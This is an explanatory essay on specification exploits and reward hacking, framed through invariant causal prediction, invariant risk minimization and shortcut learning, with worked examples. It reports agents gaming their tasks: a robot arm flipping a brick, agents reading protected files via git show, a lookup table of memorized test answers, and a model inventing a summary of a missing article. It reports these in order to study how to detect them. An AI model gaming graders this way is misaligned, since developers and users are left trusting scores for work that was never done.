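# Specification exploits as reliance on spurious features: what causal invariance and shortcut learning can show about an agent's strategy

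## What does it mean to call an exploit reliance on a spurious feature?

A specification exploit is a strategy that scores well through a flaw in a task or its grading without achieving what the designer intended. The agent using the strategy can be any AI system that acts toward a goal, such as a program that moves a robot arm, a player of a video game, or a language model that repairs code. The agent's *score* is the reward or grade it receives, and it imperfectly measures the *intended outcome*, which is what the designer wanted. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes behavior more likely based only on how well it scores. Training therefore also reinforces behavior that scores highly for a bad reason.

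One proposal for catching exploits is to change the conditions under which the agent runs and check whether it still succeeds. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have a similar rule for predictive models, which is to trust the features whose relationship to the outcome stays the same across data sources. The comparison is appealing partly because the work on predictive models has exact definitions and theorems, which the study of exploits mostly lacks.

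### A flipped brick and a move in Go

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movements almost never produce a stack. So they added rewards for partial progress. The arm received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for getting that brick at least 3 centimeters above the table, and 1 for the stack. They justified the 0.25 reward by writing that such a height is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick."

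Popov and colleagues report that, during the design work, some agents flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward tracked the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. The arm collected the reward and skipped the difficult work of gripping the brick, carrying it and setting it down in line with the other one.

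Krakovna and colleagues compare this surprise with a very different one, the famous 37th move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behavior, quotes David Silver of DeepMind on the move. It was a "shoulder hit," which Go players learn to place on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo placed it on the fifth. Some players thought the operator had put the stone in the wrong spot. AlphaGo won the game, and the idea has since become part of ordinary Go knowledge.

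ALSO surprising strategy isn't necessarily an exploit. AlphaGo's Move 37 isn't usually called one, although, much like the flipped brick, no human had suggested it, experts found it bizarre, and it worked. The difference is in how the score relates to the intended outcome. AlphaGo was scored on winning at Go, which is what its designers wanted. In the brick task, the designers wanted a stack, but the score measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which the agent could raise by flipping the brick over.

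That is easy to see in a short video of a robot arm, but much harder when an agent has completed thousands of runs that no one has watched. Krakovna and colleagues place the two kinds of unexpected solution at opposite ends of a spectrum and concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them." The detection proposal attempts to provide one.

### Change the environment and see what survives

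An *environment* is one set of conditions under which someone runs an agent or collects data. A *perturbation test* compares a strategy's score before and after a change that should not affect legitimate success. A tester who already suspects a particular flaw would naturally use a *patched environment*, a copy of the original with that flaw removed or altered. In the brick example, the patch might measure height at the top face. An arm that flips the brick would then earn nothing for grasping, while an arm that lifts it would keep its reward.

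Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) state the reasoning most openly in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. They write that legitimate improvements should be robust to "perturbations that alter exploitable features while preserving task ..." If an agent's high reward disappears after a slight change in the physics of a simulation, they conclude that "the agent was exploiting a simulation bug." They apply the same reasoning to language models, whose answers may get high grades because of bullet points and headings, and use it to build a detector called the Evaluator Stress Test.

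If legitimate success survives a certain kind of change, then a success that does not survive it is not legitimate. But surviving the change does not show that a success is legitimate, because the score may still come from a flaw that the change happened not to affect.

The premise also requires that the change preserve whatever is relevant to the task, and somebody has to decide what that is. Suppose a critic of AlphaGo shifted a few stones on the board and found that Move 37 was now a blunder. This wouldn't show that the move was an exploit, because a good move in Go is supposed to depend on where the stones are. For the brick, by contrast, the choice of reference point clearly should not matter. We know both of these things because we understand the purpose of Go and of stacking, not because of the test results.

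People who maintain benchmarks, the standard task sets on which developers compare AI systems, routinely use patched environments. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes repairs to tasks that agents had passed by reading protected information. In one case, the agent had used "git show," a command that displays stored versions of a project's files. After the repair, the maintainers replayed the command, which now failed, and then let agents attempt the task afresh, which produced legitimate passes. They found that replay alone was not enough. In one repair, a live rerun revealed an extra copy of the protected content, which an agent had read in one of seven attempts. After the maintainers deleted that copy, new runs with two models produced one legitimate pass and no further reading of the protected material.

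A replay holds the agent's strategy fixed and changes the environment, so its result is evidence about that strategy. In a fresh run, the agent can choose a different strategy, and an agent that cheated before the repair may pass honestly after it. The result is therefore mostly evidence about the repaired task, namely whether it still has an honest solution and whether it has another leak.

### The cow and the pasture

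The standard illustration of the rule for predictors uses pictures of cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave such pictures to a commercial image-recognition service. The service labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for a picture of cows on a beach were "no person," "water," "beach," "outdoors" and "seashore."

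Beery and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is stronger evidence than three pictures. They used images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, and trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. The classifier got 19 percent of new pictures from those sites wrong, compared with 41 percent of pictures from other sites in the region, which had the same species in a similar overall mix and differed mainly in background.

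*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) uses a thought experiment about cows to show how one might detect reliance on a spurious feature. A network trained to tell cows from camels learns to label green landscapes as cows, because most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and that 80 percent of the cows in the first and 90 percent in the second stand on green pasture. To complete the arithmetic, suppose also that each country supplies as many camels as cows, and that 20 percent of the camels in the first and 10 percent in the second stand on green. A picture with a green background then shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. Pooling equal numbers of pictures from each country gives 0.85 and hides this difference. Comparing the countries separately reveals it, which gives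 a reason to distrust the background even before the network sees a cow in a new setting, such as a beach.

Here the environment is the country of origin. Arjovsky and colleagues use "environment" broadly, for different places, times, measuring circumstances or experimental interventions. A *spurious feature*, such as the green background, predicts the outcome in some environments through a relation that does not hold in others. An *invariant feature* has the same statistical relation to the outcome in every environment considered. The animal's shape would ideally be one.

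The word "considered" matters in that definition, because the background would have passed as invariant if both countries had shown the same 80 percent. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, states that the method Arjovsky and colleagues propose succeeds only if the spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the relevant relations stay the same. "Spurious" also has an older meaning in statistics, which is that a relation is coincidental or due to some outside variable. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives both this meaning and a second one, that a relation tends to change when the data do. The parallel with exploits draws on the second meaning, and a relation can be spurious in one sense but not the other.

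To call an exploit reliance on a spurious feature is to claim only that the strategy's high score depends on something in the environment whose link to the score would break under a change that leaves the intended task as it was. Flipping the brick is rather like calling every green picture a cow. The flip works as long as the program measures height at the bottom face, just as the cow label works as long as cows stay on grass. Either circumstance could change without changing what counts as stacking or as a cow.

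*Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, an early paper on training robots in simulation, advises designers who cannot match real-world noise to add too much rather than too little, because learning algorithms "may take advantage of spurious regularities." This random noise is a crude perturbation, applied during training instead of afterwards.

### Shortcuts and the intended solution

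The idea of a shortcut connects the cow and brick examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions such as those of the real world. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by at least three rules. It could go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Ordinary test pictures follow the same pattern as the training pictures, so they can't show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had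 learned position.

Whether position or shape is the shortcut depends on which solution was intended, and Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder." If a client wanted pictures sorted by where the object sits, a fair test would keep the positions and scramble the shapes, and a network that had learned shape would fail. A rule is therefore a shortcut only if it fails under changes that the intended rule would survive; failure under changed conditions is not enough by itself. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly require any good test of this kind to have a well-defined intended solution.

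The best example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" is about rats, and its source is a personal communication from the early 1990s. The rats ran a maze with painted walls and seemed to distinguish fine shades of color, which was surprising because rats have crude color vision. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Controlling for smell was effectively a perturbation test, and it was decisive because everyone involved had agreed beforehand that the experiment was about sight.

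Geirhos and colleagues list exploits by trained agents among their examples of shortcuts, including a program that paused Tetris so that it would never lose. It is debatable whether exploits and shortcuts are the same thing, but the concept of a shortcut, borrowed from the study of predictors, already refers to somebody's intention. Testing whether a strategy is stable across environments therefore does not remove the need to ask what the designer wanted. The test may still be useful, because people often agree about the intention but do not know what the agent is doing, and they can learn something about that by changing the environment.

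### Two kinds of flaw, and an overworked term

Exploits also differ in where the flaw is. Dharna and colleagues distinguish faulty scoring rules from environments that allow too much, and their accounts of one benchmark, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, include an example of each. The designers rewarded agents for damaging the enemy, including its shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields, so the agents learned to spare those units, wait for the shields to recover, and strike again. Every move was legal within the game, and the fault lay in what the score counted. In other experiments, the agents left the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought quite well on their behalf. The goal of winning was reasonable, and the fault lay in an environment that let the agents leave that area.

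Designers usually repair a faulty scoring rule by rewriting the reward, and a loose environment by fixing the bug or adding the missing constraint. Dharna and colleagues admit that the distinction between the two is unclear. The StarCraft designers changed the boundary of the area, but if they had penalized the agents for leaving it, the same behavior would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

Even if the distinction is fuzzy, it affects what a perturbation test can be expected to catch. In a hide-and-seek game in a physics simulator, agents learned to "surf" on top of boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along whether or not they stood on the ground. Changing that piece of physics would remove the exploit. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same reappearing targets and never finished the course, but its average score was 20 percent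 above that of human players. A slight change in how the boat handles would probably leave that score about the same. The diagnosis that Akter and colleagues draw from altered physics therefore fits the box surfers well but fits the boat agent poorly. To disrupt the boat agent's strategy, a tester would have to move the targets or change what they are worth, and would need some idea of the flaw to think of doing so.

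Much of the literature calls all of this "reward hacking," but the term has more than one sense. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note that some writers reserve it for exploiting rewards during training, while others apply it to exploiting any evaluation, even when a finished model does so and receives no reward. Their own definition covers actions that score highly but that the model's developers or users did not intend. In one of their tests, a language model has to summarize several articles, one of which is missing, and learns that the grader checks little beyond the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of the missing article. Every frontier model they tested exploited the task at least sometimes in most of their eight settings. "Specification exploit" covers both these cases and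 the flipped brick, whether or not training rewarded the behavior.

Their definition, like that of Geirhos and colleagues, refers to what somebody intended. A perturbation test shows only whether a score held up or fell when something changed. The difficulty is deciding whether the score's stability or instability justifies a judgment about a strategy.

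## How do invariance methods find features that stay reliable?

Statisticians have worked out when stability justifies the related conclusion that one variable causes another. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) proposed invariant causal prediction (ICP), which looks for the causes of a target by finding predictions that hold up across environments. Machine-learning researchers later adapted the idea to images and other data for which nobody can list the candidate causes.

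### What should stay the same

Suppose an agronomist wants to know what determines wheat yields, and has records of rainfall, fertilizer use and the local price of wheat from several regions. Rainfall and fertilizer affect the yield, and the yield affects the price, since a good harvest pushes the price down. All of these vary from region to region, and so does the relation between price and yield. The price carries a lot of information about the harvest in a free market, but none where the government fixes it. But the yield from a given amount of rain and fertilizer depends on how wheat grows, which we can suppose is the same everywhere.

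ICP turns this into an assumption. In every environment,

target = g(direct causes, noise)

where g is the same function everywhere, and the noise has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the direct causes. A direct cause is a variable that appears in this equation, as opposed to one that acts only through other variables. The causes themselves may have any distribution at all, and so may the remaining variables. Peters and colleagues show that the assumption amounts to saying that the target's *conditional distribution* given its direct causes is identical in all environments. In the example, this is the spread of yields among fields that had the same rain and the same fertilizer.

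Economists discussed this property of causal relations in the 1940s under the name "autonomy." Invariance methods later reversed the reasoning. If the direct causes always give a stable prediction, an analyst who does not know the causes can search for stable predictions to learn something about what the causes are.

### Testing every set of variables

For every possible set of candidate variables, including the empty set, the analyst tests whether the target's distribution given that set is the same in all environments. In the faster of two versions that Peters and colleagues describe, the analyst pools the data from all environments and fits one linear regression, which predicts the target as a weighted sum of the variables in the set. The analyst then computes the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values, and uses standard tests to compare their mean and variance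 between environments. If either differs by more than chance would plausibly explain, the analyst rejects the set.

Rainfall alone would fail this test if farmers in one region used more fertilizer, because the same rainfall would then come with a bigger harvest there. A set that included price should also fail, because the relationship between price and harvest changes with the market rules.

Usually several sets pass, and ICP reports only the variables that all of them share. In a simulated example by Peters and colleagues, two variables, X2 and X3, cause the target, and the second environment differs from the first by an intervention on X3. The test rejected X3 alone because its regression coefficient differed between the environments. It rejected X4 alone because the residual variance differed, although the coefficients looked similar. Only {X2, X3} and {X2, X3, X4} passed, and their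 intersection, {X2, X3}, is the correct set of causes.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that some sets with superfluous members must pass. If the environments differ in enough ways, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the target and none of its direct or indirect effects. Rainfall, fertilizer and the name of the farmer's dog would pass together, because the dog's name adds nothing to the prediction and so can't make it unstable. Stability alone therefore cannot single out the direct causes, but they are the smallest set that passes, so intersecting all the passing sets recovers them.

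If the analyst runs each ICP test at the 5 percent level, there is at least a 95 percent probability that every variable ICP returns is a direct cause. This is because the set of true causes is one of the candidate sets, and a valid test wrongly rejects it at most 5 percent of the time. ICP returns the intersection of the accepted sets, so whenever the true set is accepted, every variable returned belongs to it.

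This argument holds even if the environments are uninformative. If they are all alike, the target has the same distribution in each, so the empty set passes, the intersection is empty, and ICP identifies no causes. Randomly splitting one uniform dataset in half gives this result, as it should. Adding environments can enlarge but never shrink the set of causes that the method could identify with unlimited data.

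Splitting the data non-randomly can work better than splitting it at random. Peters and colleagues used observational records of 4,739 American high-school pupils to ask which of 13 attributes influence whether a pupil later earns a bachelor's degree. They made two environments by separating pupils who lived within ten miles of a four-year college from those who lived farther away. This split is valid because the distance came before the degree and so cannot be an effect of it. Of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. When all the passing sets were taken into account, only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree had effects clearly different from zero.

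This caution can keep ICP from identifying every cause. In simulations that Peters and colleagues ran under 100 different settings, ICP kept the rate of false claims below the promised 5 percent, while every rival method reached 40 percent or more in some settings. But a rival was best at recovering the exact set of causes in most settings, and ICP was best in only 23. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) still lists limited statistical power among ICP's main weaknesses, along with the number of sets to search, which doubles with each added variable. It replaces the exhaustive search with an optimization that can discard many sets without testing them.

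The guarantee also depends on having a valid test, which is hard to design. Patel studied a version that does not assume a linear relation. Two natural designs for the test were meant to reject a truly invariant set 5 percent of the time, but they rejected it 49 percent and 100 percent of the time. If a test rejects the true set of causes, the proof above no longer guarantees the result.

### No environment may tamper with the target

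The assumption allows environments to differ in any way that does not alter the mechanism producing the target. Rainfall and price policy can differ, for example, but a new variety of wheat in one region violates the assumption, because it changes the yield that a given amount of rain and fertilizer produces. Every feature then fails the test, including the true causes.

Peters and colleagues show that, with enough data and under fairly standard conditions, no set of predictors passes the invariance test if some environment includes a direct intervention on the target. ICP then makes no causal claims. For cases in which such interventions are rare, they suggest assuming that at most a small number of environments are affected, without knowing which, and accepting a set if it is stable across all but that number.

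Invariant causal prediction (ICP) requires the mechanism that produces the target to stay the same across environments. This condition matters when applying ICP to exploits because, if the target is an agent's score, a tester who repairs the grader changes that mechanism.

### Eight claims about yeast

In most applications nobody knows the true causes, so ICP's answers can't be checked. Yeast is an exception, because biologists can delete a gene and measure the effect. Peters and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 mutant strains, each missing one gene. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the mutants as the other. They then took each gene in turn as the target and used ICP to search for other genes whose activity influences it.

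They divided the mutants into three groups so that they could check each claim against data the method had not used. To test whether gene A influences gene B, they left out the whole group containing the strain without gene A. They also left out the strain without gene B, because the method does not allow interventions on the target. They then looked at the strain without gene A, and counted a claim as correct if deleting A had pushed B's activity into the top or bottom 1 percent of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2 percent of all pairs meet this standard, so a random guess would be right about that often.

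ICP produced eight claims that could be checked, and six were correct. Several rival methods, some based on simple correlation and some on reconstructing the network of causes, were each judged on their eight strongest claims, and each got only one or two right. Random guessing would get more than four right less than once in a thousand tries.

Getting six of eight claims right is impressive, but eight is a small number. When Peters and colleagues varied the details of their procedure, the share of correct claims ranged from 9 of 21 (43 percent) to 1 of 1. All of these results beat guessing, though 43 percent is much lower than 75 percent. If the method's assumptions had held, the significance level should have kept the chance of even one false claim to about 1 percent, yet two claims were counted as false. Peters and colleagues think the assumptions probably failed, since genes may influence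 each other in nonlinear ways and unmeasured variables may act on both genes in a pair. One of the two errors may also be a real effect that the 1 percent criterion missed.

ICP also named only eight effects. There are about nine million ordered gene pairs in which the first gene has a deletion strain, and roughly 800,000 of them would count as real effects by the criterion. ICP named so few partly because Peters and colleagues kept only results in which a single gene emerged as the cause, but mostly because the method names no cause when the evidence is inconclusive.

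### A cause, an effect and two noise levels

In their paper on invariant risk minimization, which the thought experiment about cows and camels introduces, Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example that shows both why invariance is attractive and where ICP runs into trouble. There are three variables:

X1 = noise with variance σ²

Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

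X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2. The variance σ² is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second.

A regression of Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, which is the causal relation. A regression on both variables gives X2 a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 10/11, or about 0.91, in the first environment and 20/21, or about 0.95, in the second. The coefficient of X1 falls from 0.09 to 0.05. This happens because the best prediction weights each variable by its precision. X2 differs from Y by noise of variance 1 in both environments, while X1 differs from Y by noise of variance σ², so X1 gets less weight as σ² grows.

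The effect, X2, is a far better predictor than X1. A regression on both variables has a mean squared error of about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, while a regression on X1 alone has errors of 10 and 20. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the ordinary practice of minimizing average error on the pooled training data, therefore chooses the regression on both. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, it gives X2 a weight of about 0.94.

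Suppose that in a new environment someone sets X2 to one million regardless of Y. The ERM predictor is off by nearly a million, while the prediction from X1 is as good as before. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that predicting Y as X1 with a coefficient of 1 is the only rule whose error stays bounded over all such changes.

ICP's residual test is unsuitable for finding this rule because it requires the residuals to have the same distribution in every environment. The residual here, Y minus X1, is noise with variance 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, so ICP rejects the correct answer. ICP does not allow this change because the noise in Y is part of the mechanism that produces Y.

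With unlimited data, ICP would reject every other set too and return no causes. With moderate amounts of data, it could return a false one. For X2 alone, and for X1 and X2 together, the residual variances in the two environments differ by less than 5 percent, which a test on a thousand observations per environment would usually miss. The test would easily detect the doubled variance for X1 alone and for the empty set. Only {X2} and {X1, X2} would then pass, and because their intersection is X2, ICP would wrongly identify X2, an effect, as a cause. Violating the assumption about the target therefore does not always lead to an empty result.

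### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues let the amount of noise in the target vary, within limits, and require only that the target's average value given its causes stay the same. This is enough for prediction under squared error, because the best prediction is then that average. Patel notes that this condition is strictly weaker than the one ICP tests.

They also looked beyond ICP because it needs a list of meaningful variables, and a picture of a cow has only pixels. No set of pixels causes the label "cow." If anything in the picture has a stable relation to the label, it is something like the animal's shape, which a program must first compute from the pixels.

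*Invariant risk minimization*, or IRM, therefore learns a representation, which is a function that turns the raw input into new features, and a classifier that turns those features into a prediction. Given the representation, the same classifier must be the best possible one in every training environment. In the cows and camels example, a representation that keeps the background fails this requirement, because the best prediction for a green picture differs between the two countries. A representation that keeps only the animal's shape could pass.

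In symbols, write Φ for the representation, w for the classifier and Rₑ for the average error in environment e. The objective is then to

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the condition that, for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower Rₑ than w.

The sum is the ordinary training error. It is needed because a representation that discards all of its input satisfies the condition whenever the target has the same average in every environment, but is useless. The condition makes the problem hard because it makes it *bilevel*, meaning that there are optimization problems inside an optimization problem. Checking a single candidate representation requires finding the best classifier separately in each environment, and training a neural network means trying a great many representations.

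The practical version, IRMv1, avoids the inner problems by a trick. It lets Φ produce the prediction itself and fixes the classifier to be multiplication by the number 1. It then checks, in each environment, whether multiplying all the predictions by slightly more or slightly less than 1 would reduce the error. If so, the fixed classifier was not the best one there. The objective becomes

minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²] over Φ.

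The slope is a derivative, or gradient, which neural-network software computes efficiently. The developer picks λ to set how much weight invariance gets relative to accuracy. When λ = 0, the method is the same as ERM.

The example with X1 and X2 shows how the penalty works. The ERM predictor puts a weight of about 0.06 on X1 and 0.94 on X2. Its predictions are slightly too large in the first environment, where shrinking them by 1.5 percent would reduce the error. They are slightly too small in the second, where the best correction is to enlarge them by 0.8 percent. As the predictions are scaled up, the slopes of the error in the two environments are about 0.59 and −0.59. These slopes cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM arrives at these weights, but they don't cancel in the penalty because it squares them before adding.

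It is possible to say exactly which linear predictors escape the penalty. With weight a on X1 and b on X2, the slope is zero when

σ²[(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] + b² = 0.

This must hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket must be zero, so b² = 0. X2 therefore gets no weight, and a is either 1 or 0. Setting a = 0 predicts zero for everything and has twice the error of a = 1, so two environments are enough here to single out the causal rule.

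But the penalty has to be weighted heavily to remove the spurious feature. The ERM predictor's errors in the two environments add up to less than 2, while those of the causal rule, which uses X1 alone, add up to 30. The ERM predictor's squared slopes add up to only 0.69, so a developer would have to set λ above about 41 for the objective to rank the causal rule ahead of this one competitor.

ICP gives a list of causes, which may be empty, with a bound on the chance of error, while IRM always gives a predictor. Zhang and colleagues observe that IRM does not in general guarantee recovery of the causes, even in linear problems, and that methods of this type may rely on non-causal variables without warning when environments differ too little. But in simulations with 20 input variables and three environments, Arjovsky and colleagues found that IRM estimated the causal weights far more accurately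 than ICP, which tended to reject most variables, including the real causes. IRM's behavior is probably preferable for prediction, but ICP's option of returning no verdict is valuable when the aim is to accuse an agent of relying on a flaw.

### Digits in red and green

The best-known demonstration of IRM on images is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a classifier that reads every digit perfectly is right only 75 percent of the time. They then colored each image red or green to match its final label, except in 20 percent of cases in the first training environment, 10 percent in the second, and 90 percent in the test environment.

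Color therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, where it is right 85 percent of the time on average, but in the test it is right only 10 percent of the time. Shape is right 75 percent of the time in both. Arjovsky and colleagues trained one network by ERM and another by IRMv1. As a benchmark, they trained a third by ERM on gray images, so it could not use color. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

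| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible use of shape alone | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

The ERM network did much worse than chance in the test because it had learned to rely on color. IRM's accuracy was nearly 17 points lower than ERM's in training but 50 points higher in the test. Nobody specified that color was the problem, and the only evidence in the training data was that color predicted the label correctly 80 percent of the time in one environment and 90 percent in the other.

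Arjovsky and colleagues say that the color-blind network does "only slightly" better than IRM. That is a little generous to IRM, because the gap is six points on a scale that effectively runs from 50 to 75. Still, a designer can build a color-blind network only after realizing that color is the shortcut, and IRM does not require that knowledge.

### The same problem with two bits

Neural networks make it hard to see why a method worked. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce Colored MNIST to a problem that can be solved by hand. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input, representing shape, is a copy of the label whose sign is flipped with probability α. The other, representing color, is a copy whose sign is flipped with probability β. The pair (α, β) therefore describes an environment completely. The training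 environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), and the test environment is (0.25, 0.9), as in the original.

ERM predicts 0.89 when shape and color both indicate +1. When color indicates +1 and shape indicates −1, it predicts 0.31, which is still positive, so color always determines the sign and shape only adjusts the confidence. IRM predicts 0.5 when shape indicates +1 and −0.5 when shape indicates −1, regardless of color. When shape indicates +1, three quarters of the labels are +1 and one quarter are −1, so the average label is 0.5.

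The predictor has to drop color because no single prediction from shape and color together is best in both training environments. When both features indicate +1, the label is +1 with probability 0.96 in the first environment and 0.92 in the second. Given only that shape indicates +1, the probability is 0.75 in each. Kamath and colleagues show that the only predictors that meet IRM's full condition over this family of environments are the one based on shape and the one that always predicts zero.

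Loss here is half the squared error. In training, the ERM predictor has an average loss of about 0.22, and the IRM predictor 0.375. In the test environment, the ERM predictor's loss rises to 0.985, worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero, and it gets the sign wrong 90 percent of the time. The IRM predictor's loss stays at 0.375. IRM's simplified condition, on which IRMv1 is based, leads to the same predictor as IRM in this case, although Kamath and colleagues show that the condition fails in a closely related case.

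Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, repeated the experiment on images and got a similar test accuracy of 66.2 percent. They also built a text version, in which the task was to classify sentences as positive or negative. Each sentence ended in a period or an exclamation mark, which matched the label 80 or 90 percent of the time in training but only 10 percent of the time in the test. As with the digits, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random. ERM scored 30.4 percent in the test and IRMv1 scored 61.4 percent. A model trained with the flipped labels but without the misleading punctuation scored 61.5 percent, nearly the same as IRMv1.

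Choe and colleagues varied the reliability of shape by flipping more digit labels in one training environment than in the other, where the original experiment had flipped a quarter in both. IRMv1 still performed well when the difference was small. But when the reliability of shape varied as much between environments as that of color, by 10 percentage points, test accuracy dropped to about 50 percent, the level of chance. As the gap for shape widened further, accuracy fell toward that of ERM, which relies on color. Choe and colleagues conclude that the algorithm gives more weight to whichever factor is more invariant. The designers intended the network to use shape, but the objective doesn't include that intention. The network learned shape in the original experiment only because shape's reliability varied less between environments than color's.

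## What are the label, the features and the environments when an agent is judged?

Invariance methods need a target (for a classifier, the label), some features that might predict it, and several environments in which to compare the two. These are harder to name for an agent suspected of an exploit than they were for wheat yields, and the obvious target is a bad choice. Published work on invariance does not define these for exploits, so what follows is a proposal with made-up numbers, except for claims attributed to a named researcher.

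### A program that counts days

Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that counts the days between two dates, and it can see the five tests that will determine its score. It can write either the calendar arithmetic or a table that lists the five test inputs with their answers. Both programs pass all five tests, but only the arithmetic is useful to the person who asked for the function.

Agents also do this on a larger scale. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with visible tests, and one resulting "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorized test inputs.

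Suppose 100 runs on the day-counting task produce 60 correct programs, 30 incorrect programs with a table of test answers, and 10 incorrect programs without one. Ninety programs pass the task's five tests. A tester then builds a patched environment by replacing those tests with five others for the same function, and only the 60 correct programs pass.

### If the score is the target

The score is the natural choice of label because the tester can see it. The candidate features are whether a program is correct and whether it contains a table.

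The table causes the score, since pasting it into an empty file raises the result from zero to five out of five. The relation is not a coincidence, so it is not spurious in the older statistical sense. If the tester compared environments that left the tests unchanged, such as several models attempting the same task, the table would go with a pass in every environment. With enough data and enough variety among the models, ICP would correctly identify the table as a cause of the score.

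Only changing the tests breaks the link. But the tests turn a program into a score, so changing them violates ICP's rule against intervening on the target. The table below shows what happens if the tester changes them anyway. For each set of features, it gives one group of programs whose pass rate should have stayed the same.

| Features in the set | Group of programs | Pass rate, original tests | Pass rate, new tests |
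|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 90% | 60% |
| Correctness | Incorrect | 75% | 0% |
| Table | With a table | 100% | 0% |
| Both | Incorrect, with a table | 100% | 0% |

Every set fails, so ICP returns no causes. Peters and colleagues suggest tolerating a few deviant environments when interventions on the target are rare. Doing so here would make things worse, because ICP would discard the patched environment, which provides the only evidence against the table.

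The tester can get around the prohibition by defining the feature as whether a program contains a table that matches the tests in use, rather than whether it contains any table. The grader then applies the same rule in both environments, passing a program if it is correct or if its table matches. Replacing the tests now changes a feature, which ICP permits. Correctness alone still fails the invariance test. A matching table alone also fails, because programs without one pass 86 percent of the time under the old tests and 60 percent under the new ones. The two features together pass the invariance test, so ICP returns both as causes of the score.

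That report is true but useless, since it doesn't distinguish the table from the arithmetic. The flipped brick would give the same result, because the height of whichever face the program measures causes the reward in every version of the task. An exploit, described precisely enough, is an invariant cause of the score, so when the score is the target, stability can't be used to separate exploits from honest work.

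### If the intended outcome is the target

Now let the target be whether the program counts days correctly for any two dates. The score then becomes one of the features. It is a good guide to the target when programs pass because they are correct, but not when a program passes by looking up the answers in a table.

The new tests no longer cause a problem, because they affect how a feature arises but not whether a program counts days correctly. The tester can also treat different sources of programs as environments. Suppose that when programmers write the function without seeing the tests, 95 percent of the programs that pass are correct. Of the agent's 90 passing programs, 60 (67 percent) are correct. The link between passing and being correct therefore varies with the source, which makes a pass a spurious feature in the same sense as the green pasture.

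This seems the sensible way to understand the comparison, although it shifts some of the blame to the developer, who relies on a spurious feature by taking a high score as a sign of a good program. The agent only supplies programs for which that inference fails.

This version is hard to use because nobody has measured the target. Both ICP and IRM need the target's value in every environment, but the developer adopted a score because the intended outcome was difficult to observe. A tester who could observe that outcome for every program could judge the programs without an invariance method.

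In practice, testers substitute a better score for the true objective. Zhao and colleagues wrote a second set of tests and hid them from the agent. In their database task, the visible tests check separately that a program can join tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The hidden tests require nothing beyond the written specification, and for each task a reference program passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues use the hidden pass rate in place of the true objective and measure gaming by how far the visible pass rate exceeds it.

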